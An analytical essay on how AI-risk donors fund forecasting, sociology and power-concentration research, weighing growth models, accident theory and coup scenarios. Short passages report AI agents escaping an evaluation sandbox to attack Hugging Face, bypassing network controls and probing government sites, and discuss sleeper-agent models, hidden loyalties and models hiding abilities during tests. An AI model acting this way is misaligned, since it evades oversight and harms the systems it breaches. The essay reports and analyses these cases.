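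The need to decide does not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection about very large stakes. Bostrom calculates that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, because so many people could live in the future. With a payoff that large, any probability above zero is enough to outweigh other causes, so the quality of the estimate no longer matters. Cremer and Kemp suggest requiring a risk to pass some test of plausibility before it receives resources. Open Philanthropy limits the problem in another way by dividing its budget between worldviews, so an enormous hypothetical payoff can dominate only the share set aside for worldviews that accept it.

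## What sociology, anthropology and political economy would add

Growth models depend on guesses about technology, such as how fast software improves. They also depend on guesses about people, such as how soon companies hand work to machines, what owners do with the profits, whether a region lets a data center connect to its grid, and whether anyone stops a training run. Modelers usually give the human factors a fixed value or leave them out. Sociologists, anthropologists and political economists study such behavior directly, and the best case for funding them is that they could supply better estimates. That case is mostly inferred from the models' arithmetic, since these scholars seldom write about growth models.

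### The pace of automation

Davidson's takeoff model leaves out deployment time, and Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck formula shows how much that can matter. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if AI takes over half of the economy's work and does it perfectly. If reluctant organizations hand over only half of the tasks that AI could do, machines do a quarter of the work and output rises by a third, so two-thirds of the gain is lost.

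The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied one reason for such reluctance during fieldwork in the 1980s and 1990s among builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. She found that the builders treated knowledge as rules an expert could recite and overlooked much of what people know only through practice. This helps explain why the programs often failed in ordinary situations that nobody had thought to describe. A similar study today could track which tasks a hospital gives to an AI agent and which it later returns to staff.

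Economists do some of this work too. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity until about four decades after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their plants around individual motors. Fieldwork could help a modeler judge whether the delay will be shorter for AI agents, which need no new building.

### Reinvestment

Explosive growth also requires continued investment in machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy whose AI workers cost $30,000 each has to invest about 32 percent of its output. Whether it invests that much depends partly on who receives the income.

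Suppose owners of capital save half of their income and everyone else saves 5 percent. If owners receive 40 percent of all income, the economy saves 23 percent of output, which is too little for a growth explosion. If automation raises the owners' share to 80 percent, the economy saves 41 percent, which is more than enough. But if the state taxes half of the owners' income and distributes it to everyone else, saving falls back to 23 percent and the explosion doesn't happen.

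These numbers are invented, and a government could invest the tax revenue itself. Still, in this example a tax law determines whether growth explodes, so a political economist would ask who could pass or block such a law. Institutional economists such as Acemoglu ask similar questions. Owners might also spend their profits on land or political influence instead of chips, a possibility that overlaps with donor-funded work on coups.

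### The supply of compute and the chance of a halt

Forecasters of compute usually assume that companies with enough money can keep adding chips. But data centers also need power, so a hold on grid approvals like the one in Texas can delay growth that a company has already paid for. Governments can restrict chip exports, and residents may object to higher electricity bills. A forecaster who extends the trend in training compute treats these constraints as random deviations from it.

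Forecasters also tend to assume that companies will not stop, as Davidson and colleagues did in their six-year simulation. But in 2026 two leading companies interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

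In September OpenAI went further and paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders could not easily tell why it had paused. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), reported that an agent triggered the pause by slipping past network controls on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

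The table shows how much such events would change a compute forecast. It uses the earlier example of a million-fold gap in effective compute, with training compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold.

| What happens | Wait |
|---|---|
| The trend continues smoothly | 5.1 years |
| All progress stops for one month in every twelve | 5.6 years |
| Training compute stops growing for one year, then recovers its old rate | 5.7 years |
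| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year from now on | 6.9 years |
| All progress stops for two years | 7.1 years |

A pause of a few weeks barely changes the forecast date, and the actual pauses probably caused less delay than the table implies, because companies could keep buying chips and improving software in the meantime. A donor would learn more from knowing whether Texas is an exception or the start of wider local resistance, and what would make a company stop for years. Extending the compute trend cannot answer either question.

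### Accidents in complex organizations

One likely cause of a long halt is a serious accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. Such systems have two features:

- Interactive complexity: parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see.
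- Tight coupling: one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, the control room's instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a wrong picture of the reactor. Extra safety devices do not always help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest. Perrow also argued that such a plant needs people on the spot who can improvise, because it is complex, and strict central procedures, because it is tightly coupled, but that an organization can't fully have both.

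The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looks like a case of unplanned interaction between agents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped containment and broke into the company's systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. That many agents can form about 719,000 pairs, and tests of single agents could not have revealed what they would do together.

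It is less clear whether this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies his theory to a particular AI system has to explain the relevant interactions. The incident fits his complexity condition well. Tight coupling is harder to show, since the attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, which may have left time to intervene had anyone been watching.

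Drawing on Perrow, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI developers can't prevent every accident, so they should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes. For a growth modeler, the lesson is that a halt may become more likely as companies run more agents. OpenAI's August pause came soon after the attack, though one case is weak evidence for a trend.

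### Normalized deviance

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how organizations come to accept warning signs. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) draws on documents and interviews to reconstruct years of decisions at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them.

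Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk lives, because the organization had gradually changed what counted as normal.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster, found that engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Challenger*'s last flight was the program's 25th. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent, so the clean record that misled people gave NASA almost no evidence of who was right.

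Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They look for four mechanisms:

- Production pressure: competition shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
- False assurance: people treat a release without disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy: the division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
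- Weakened oversight: regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, is an example of the last of these. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write their own safety policies and test their own compliance. They also claim that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster.

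Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof. They chose three famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Protest resignations by safety researchers and changes to companies' safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organizations that are learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, as they should if companies are learning, or competitors' moves, as they should if companies are drifting. Anyone could test this on published policies at little cost.

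The 2026 pauses count somewhat against the most pessimistic version of the argument, since the companies did stop. But NASA also grounded the shuttle for more than two years after *Challenger*, and Vaughan asked why the agency had not acted on the warnings before the accident.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied models that become more accurate because people use them. His main example, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), is the formula for pricing stock options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In the first years, market prices on the new Chicago options exchange often differed from the formula's. Then traders began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor. They bought options that looked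 cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices toward it. By the 1980s the fit was very close, but it worsened after the stock market crash of 1987 and never fully recovered.

MacKenzie had already made a related argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996), that steady technological trends such as Moore's Law persist partly because engineers and companies expect them to and invest accordingly.

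Forecasts of AI progress could work the same way, though unevenly. Of the three factors in effective compute, spending should respond most to belief, because a company that expects bigger models to pay off will build bigger data centers. Software efficiency responds less, since a confident company can hire more researchers but can't ensure that their ideas work. GATE shows how a model could help make its own forecast come true. Its developers suggest that the world invests too little in AI, and if investors acted on that, actual investment would move closer to the model's huge figures.

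Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, makes a much stronger claim in an interview by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres says that DeepMind's founders were inspired by the belief that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history, and that almost nobody would be talking about artificial general intelligence today without such ideas. The founders' interest may well have mattered at the start, but it explains less about recent spending, which companies could justify by their revenue.

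A forecast of catastrophe that persuades a government or company to act makes the catastrophe less likely, so a useful forecast may later look wrong. A donor who pays for such forecasts should therefore record who acted on them as well as score their accuracy.

### Fieldwork on the AI safety community

Researchers have also studied the people who make these forecasts. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund. They started with the fund's grants to see who did AI safety work. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that she had also interviewed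 people in the field and that most struck her as very earnest.

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read a book such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, join a campus group, take a job at an AI company and then post research on the same forums that had drawn her in. Not everyone involved shared those values. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to take a semester off teaching without asking what the funder wanted to promote.

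The study treats forecasting, one of the donors' favorite methods, as part of how the community sustains itself, though this doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Because the paper describes only one community, it can't show that AI safety researchers are more insular than, say, growth economists. Ahmed also openly criticizes the field, and told Overthink that some of its work is overpaid for what it produces. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's distance from universities, is kinder. It suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

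In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why so few of them study people. Researchers in every discipline said they valued such studies more than they practiced them. Technical researchers favored methods involving people less than sociotechnical researchers, who study technology in its social setting. Lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of funding. After losing a grant, one researcher gave up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Most participants came through a single conference, and those who agreed to interviews were probably already interested in such research.

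The largest gap is in research inside the AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies up to August 2025, found that most looked at older predictive systems. It calls for research in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, including long engagement with their teams, and acknowledges that recruiting participants there will be hard. Journalists have partly filled this gap. Qureshi introduces the writer Jasmine Sun as practicing an "anthropology of disruption", which involves attending Silicon Valley's AI parties and conferences and interviewing people off the record. This can reveal what people believe, but readers can't check off-the-record interviews as they could a study with a published method.

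### Lazar and Nelson's argument

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the best-known case for broadening the field. Their article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), appeared as Britain put £100 million into a new AI taskforce and companies cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of AI. The approach they proposed treats an AI model as part of a larger system that includes companies, users and governments.

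The argument is persuasive about what technical work leaves out. A model that passes every test can still do harm if a company gives it too much access or ignores the results. The word "only" is harder to defend, because some dangers, such as a model that hides its abilities during testing, need technical solutions whatever the surrounding institutions look like. After a Stanford workshop he co-organized in November 2023, Lazar himself said the best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

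### Whether the findings would change a grant

A funder could accept all this and still not know what to pay for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Ahmed's study, describing it as rich in description but lacking standards for better research. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post by a cognitive scientist within the community, makes the complaint more sharply. It argues that the field doesn't need many more surveys, which are most useful when the people running them have a plan for the results. The post also warns readers not to take too much from *AI safety needs social scientists*, a 2019 article by two OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. The article called for experiments on human judgment to help train AI, and the post estimates that jobs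 doing this work come up at most twice a year.

The complaint is partly out of date. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes areas of research, and Barkett and colleagues recommend projects a donor could fund, such as an anonymous system for reporting AI incidents, modeled on the one American pilots use. But a list of projects is a weak answer to it. A better test is whether a finding would have changed a grant that donors made.

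Ahmed's finding bears on the Forecasting Research Institute's $10.08 million grant. If forecasters share books, friends and funders, they probably share errors. For equally accurate forecasters, statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Ten forecasters are equivalent to about five independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to fewer than two if it is 0.5.

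A funder who took this seriously would have paid to recruit more forecasters from outside the community, or to measure how closely the existing ones were connected. It would probably still have made the grant, because the institute already included superforecasters, whose estimates of extinction risk were much lower than the AI specialists'. So Ahmed's study might have changed the design of the work, but hardly the size of the grant. The study also gives no figure for the correlation, which a funder would need to decide how much to spend on the problem.

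Vaughan's finding had been in print for more than 25 years when Open Philanthropy spent $358,850 on forecasting when AI systems would trip "tripwire" evaluations. A tripwire protects people only if someone acts when it trips. Suppose tests catch a dangerous model 60 percent of the time, and the company then holds the model back with probability *q*. The chance of stopping the model is 0.6 × *q*. A donor can choose between two projects:

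- Better tests, which raise the catch rate to 75 percent, add 0.15 × *q*.
- A stronger reporting line, which raises *q* by 20 percentage points, adds 0.12.

Better tests are a better use of the money than the reporting line only if *q* is above 80 percent. If companies act on half of their warnings, the reporting line is worth 60 percent more. These figures are invented, but Vaughan's history gives a donor good reason to doubt that *q* is as high as 80 percent in an organization under pressure to launch. That doubt could have led the donor to fund the reporting line instead, or at least to fund a study of what AI companies do with their own test results before anyone forecast when the tests would trigger warnings. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees needed $300,000 for a single study, and at that price the research might have cost less than the forecasts.

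Such a study would need a company's permission, and companies have little reason to let an ethnographer observe them ignoring warnings. But companies sometimes let outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR for 11 weeks. A donor with enough influence to help arrange such access could ask that it include meetings as well as data.

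## Donor-funded research on AI and power since 2023

AI risk donors have begun to pay for research on power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state, an economy or the world. The researchers ask some of the same questions as political economists, but most reason about AI systems that don't exist yet, and few study organizations from the inside as an ethnographer would.

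Some of this work came out of growth modeling. Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's reports on explosive growth and takeoff speed, later moved to Forethought and co-wrote the best-known report on how AI could enable a coup. His co-authors were Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

### Calls and grants

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to counter AI-driven power concentration, and expected to pay $100,000 to $500,000 for each. It chose 13 projects, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. Some resemble social research or journalism. Two news organizations, CalMatters and The Markup, will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another team will review mass surveillance laws and interview experts. Others involve engineering,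 such as a system that would let publishers charge AI companies each time they use an article.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals invited work on income redistribution and on why governments had failed to restrain the fossil fuel industry. But the Institute warned that proposals would probably fail if they dismissed AI's rapid progress or "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms." An economist who thought ordinary antitrust enforcement would be enough therefore had a poor chance of funding, although one grant went to a study of how federal agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases involving AI.

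The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its Freedom and Fairness tracks in the same year. According to its *S-Process Tracks*, the fund did so because each value tends to attract one side of politics, so evaluators looking for consensus might neglect both. In 2025, applicants who flagged one or both values received $15.4 million, or 45 percent of the money the fund recommended.

That figure greatly overstates support for research on power. The largest recommendation by the Freedom track's evaluators, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is mainly concerned with AI escaping human control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also cautions that evaluators often crossed track boundaries. Grants more closely related to power were smaller. The fund recommended $706,000, with $306,000 of it conditional on matching donations, for ACS Research, the group of Jan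 Kulveit, who is first author on the "gradual disempowerment" paper discussed below. It also recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $103,000 for Forethought. The next recommendations were due in September 2026, according to the fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or $5.1 million for 16, and reports that Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed the organization and were recommending it to donors. Until February 1, 2026, Forethought also invited people working on power concentration to ask for funding, advice or help setting up projects. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* lists the expertise it wanted, including national security, information security, antitrust and democratic backsliding, but does not state how much money was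 available.

Coefficient Giving's spending on research about power is unconfirmed. A grant of $348,993 to the Forethought Foundation, described in Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, supported academic research on global priorities, so it doesn't belong in the total. After its AI governance call closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected its giving in that area to keep growing but that its staff would spend more time looking for gaps themselves, according to a copy of the announcement on the grant-search site Granted AI. This could make it harder for outsiders to get funding, since a sociologist whom no grantmaker knows can answer an open call but may not be found by staff.

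The Future of Life Institute's call and the three smaller grants total at most $5 million, about a tenth of what Thompson's lab, Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute received through 2025. The true amount is higher, because this total excludes Forethought, which gets most of its budget from donors but also works on other subjects.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could help a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company take over a country, even an established democracy. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

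First, AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who can stop a coup today by disobeying or warning others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 percent. This example exaggerates how much protection people provide now, since plotters choose people they trust, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

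This protection can disappear without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on, and a later one might eventually control military robots. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But they planted those goals in experiments, which is still far from creating a loyalty that survives several generations and military testing.

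Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. This part of the argument depends heavily on the growth models. If software efficiency triples each year, a company with a six-month lead has software about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would make its software 243 times as efficient. A software explosion would therefore make it much easier for one company to get far ahead. If the returns to research were well below 1, its advantage would probably be smaller. The danger from robot soldiers would remain in either case, because it requires only that armies automate.

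Forethought recommends that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for hidden loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Forethought accepts that there is a real risk that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove these safeguards first, but argues that some of them can't be removed by one leader alone, and that many leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity.

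Political scientists have evidence on that reply, because rulers have long tried to protect themselves by setting up rival armed forces, which is similar to using several suppliers. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that coups are more likely to fail where such forces exist, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt. If the same holds for AI, governments would do better to divide control before they automate their armies than afterwards.

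### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone plotting to take it. They say the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's labor, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

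American workers receive about 60 percent of output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of demand. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. If AI does most of the work, less income will reach workers, and businesses will have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand work to AI even if their managers would rather keep people in charge.

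The argument about states is similar. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing might come to resemble them. Kulveit and colleagues also observe that cultural ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them, but that AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human believers.

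People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows 20-fold while the share of output spent according to people's wishes falls from 70 percent to 7 percent. People would have twice as much to spend but a tenth of their former say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

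Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. They propose measuring how much influence humans retain, for example by tracking AI's share of output separately from labor's and capital's, but say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the loss of that influence.

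The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a state that doesn't need people's work won't serve them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, so their example can't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compare AI to oil. In some resource-rich countries, rulers neglect their citizens because their income comes from natural resources, and states and companies that got their income from AI would have as little reason to invest in people. In an earlier version, Drago wrote that artificial general intelligence would be more like coal or oil than like the plow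 or the steam engine, because only very wealthy organizations could develop it and a few would control it.

Scholars disagree about whether history supports the comparison with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy will depend partly on who collects the profits. A state funded mainly by AI taxes would resemble an oil state more than one that left the profits with shareholders, though very rich shareholders have other ways to gain political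 influence.

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes three remedies:

- Protect the world against AI catastrophes, which would also weaken the case for putting AI under central control.
- Spread AI widely, first as tools that make workers more productive and later as systems loyal to individual users.
- Strengthen democratic institutions.

The second remedy has to change as AI improves. Tools that help workers can protect workers' bargaining power only while employers still need their labor. In Restrepo's extreme case, people would need to own AI systems to have any economic power.

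### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as shaping society while society barely reacts. The paper focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in whose scenario smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Kasirzadeh was one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness evaluators in 2025. In both accounts, Jedlička writes, the problems make each other worse and nothing counteracts them, although history gives reason to expect protest, new political coalitions and countries that choose different paths.

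Jedlička also thinks people's expectations could matter more than AI's abilities. The belief that AI will soon replace everyone could cause a political upheaval before AI replaces many people, much as traders' use of the options formula moved real prices in MacKenzie's history. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and expect AI to weaken all three, so the charge that they ignore resistance is partly unfair. They also address the objection that people would notice and organize, replying that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

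Jedlička's objection is stronger on timing. Strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, so the hardest fights would probably come early, before the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is complete. Those fights could lead to laws that protect people, or could give a frightened government the powers that Forethought worries about. Jedlička does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

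### Methods and omissions

These researchers mostly use threat modeling, historical analogy (as with oil states), and economic reasoning about incentives. Threat modeling comes from computer security and lays out who could cause harm and by what steps. Academic political economists also study incentives and who controls a state's income, and Kulveit and colleagues draw directly on their work. But political economists usually test such claims against records from many countries, as in the dispute over oil. Researchers on AI and power have done little testing of that kind so far, partly because the conditions they describe do not exist yet.

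Threat models can also leave out the political part of an argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual disempowerment in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and can no longer afford necessities. A regular payment to everyone would break that chain, but Kulveit and colleagues say this solution would leave people dependent on the state.

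The work has spread quickly through a small network. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, the careers charity 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on its new ranking of world problems, which puts extreme power concentration second. The charity's article *AI-enabled power grabs* is largely based on the coup report. Its *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges high uncertainty about the scale of the problem and possible solutions. A donor who finds the same concern in all three sources is therefore seeing one line of research with few independent checks.

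This research includes little fieldwork, although its argument depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues say that officials use their own judgment to soften rigid laws, citing Michael Lipsky, a political scientist who studied "street-level bureaucrats" such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. They also name sociology and anthropology among the fields needed for the problem. An ethnographer could study whether officials who use AI to process benefit claims still make exceptions, or whether officers given AI targeting systems still question orders. Such studies would show whether people in these jobs are already refusing less often, years before any army could be automated.

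The companies' present power also gets less attention than their possible future power. Companies may already hold data that regulators depend on and shape the laws that govern them. The Future of Life Institute's grant to CalMatters and The Markup directly addresses present power, but foundations outside AI risk have funded work on it more consistently. Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) records $367,500 for the AI Now Institute to study concentrated power in the technology industry over the year from November 2025. This is a modest amount, but more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Forethought.

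*Gradual Disempowerment* treats organized labor mainly as something AI will weaken. It omits what unions can do now, such as bargaining over which tasks an employer automates and who keeps the savings. The Future of Life Institute has funded unions, but for campaigning. A separate program, described in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million to involve the public and particular groups in decisions about AI. According to Granted AI, one recipient will mobilize trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. A researcher could follow those unions and record what they demand, what employers concede and whether the agreements hold as AI improves.

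## Does decision need explain the money?

Donors can describe almost any research as useful for making decisions, so their stated reasons can't settle why the money went where it did. A more informative approach is to work out what the grant record would look like if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause | What the record should show | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision need | Reports followed by changed grants; little spending on settled questions | Beliefs about timing changed spending, but mostly because of news and trend data |
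| Staff background | Grantmakers trained in economics; a new pattern when they leave | Varied training; demand for in-house research fell after Karnofsky left, but outside grants grew |
| Ease of justification | Tightly specified projects | Much general support, and many grants based on trust in a person |
| Supply of applicants | Few proposals from sociologists and anthropologists | Too few good applicants for other kinds of work; no figures by discipline |
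| Prior convictions | Belief in rapid AI progress before the research; no sceptics | Belief came first, but sceptics reviewed the research |

### Reports, beliefs and budgets

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority before it had the modeling reports. In its list of key writings, it dates its first report on AI risk to 2015 and Karnofsky's statement of his views to 2016, four years before Cotra's draft. Karnofsky did rank AI higher because of a probability, 10 percent, but that figure was his own judgment.

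Cotra's work comes closer to connecting a report with a budget. Her board member profile at Redwood Research, *Ajeya Cotra*, lists her estimates of AI timelines alongside projects on the returns to funding different causes and on how worldview diversification should shape budgets. The profile doesn't name a budget that changed as a result, so only timing and her work on both subjects link the forecasts to budgets.

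Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most direct claim that the reports controlled money. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's would decide his institute's chances of a grant. People who knew the organization replied that the reports had made little difference to technical grants. They said staff mostly focused on scenarios where AI arrived early and the danger was high, because staff thought those were easier to influence. Apart from Karnofsky's 2016 statement, both sides relied largely on memory.

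The replies are plausible, and they imply that timeline forecasts were less useful to the funder than the earlier two-grant example suggested. If preparing governments for early AI did 40 units of good instead of 10, the probability of early AI above which it was the better grant would fall from 29 percent to 4/44, or about 9 percent. Karnofsky's 10 percent, Cotra's 18 percent in 2020 and her 35 percent in 2022 would then all lead to the same grant.

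Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive clearly changed spending in 2025 and 2026. Emily Oehlsen, who runs AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, cites her shorter timelines as a reason for giving more and deciding faster. The organization also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams fund work suited to a range of arrival dates. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a funding team reports that as its timelines shortened, it put more effort into recruiting founders for new projects because it had not received good applications to fill many of the gaps it saw.

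But Oehlsen attributes her change of mind to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of AI. She doesn't mention a growth model, and she thinks most of the organization's work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer to develop. Berger did cite Epoch's and METR's data, so there is evidence that trend data influenced the people who set the budget, but no comparable evidence for the growth models.

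Several other events could explain the larger AI budget. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months before Davidson published his takeoff report, so ChatGPT could also explain changes that followed the report. Open Philanthropy (2024) said that a "chaotic macro environment" had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on catastrophic risk. It also wrote in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that Good Ventures, its main funder, was nearing the spending rate its founders would need to give away their money in their lifetimes. That left less room for Good Ventures to increase its funding, and Open Philanthropy began advising other donors on a larger scale.

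### Paying for other people's decisions

Coefficient Giving agreed to renew its funding of Epoch with $68 million after deciding that AI might arrive soon. A donor that bought forecasts only to guide its own grants should have lost interest by then. Oehlsen describes Epoch as a "public source of truth" on where AI is heading, which suggests that the funder wanted other people to use the data. Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers.

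The renewal could still make sense for the reason the funder gives. Epoch lists a first payment of $22.7 million in October 2026, about a third of the total and about 2 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. The research would pay for itself if it made the rest of the year's grants 2 or 3 percent more effective. A few better choices among large grants could produce that gain without anyone recording which forecast had helped, so the decision-need explanation is hard to reject.

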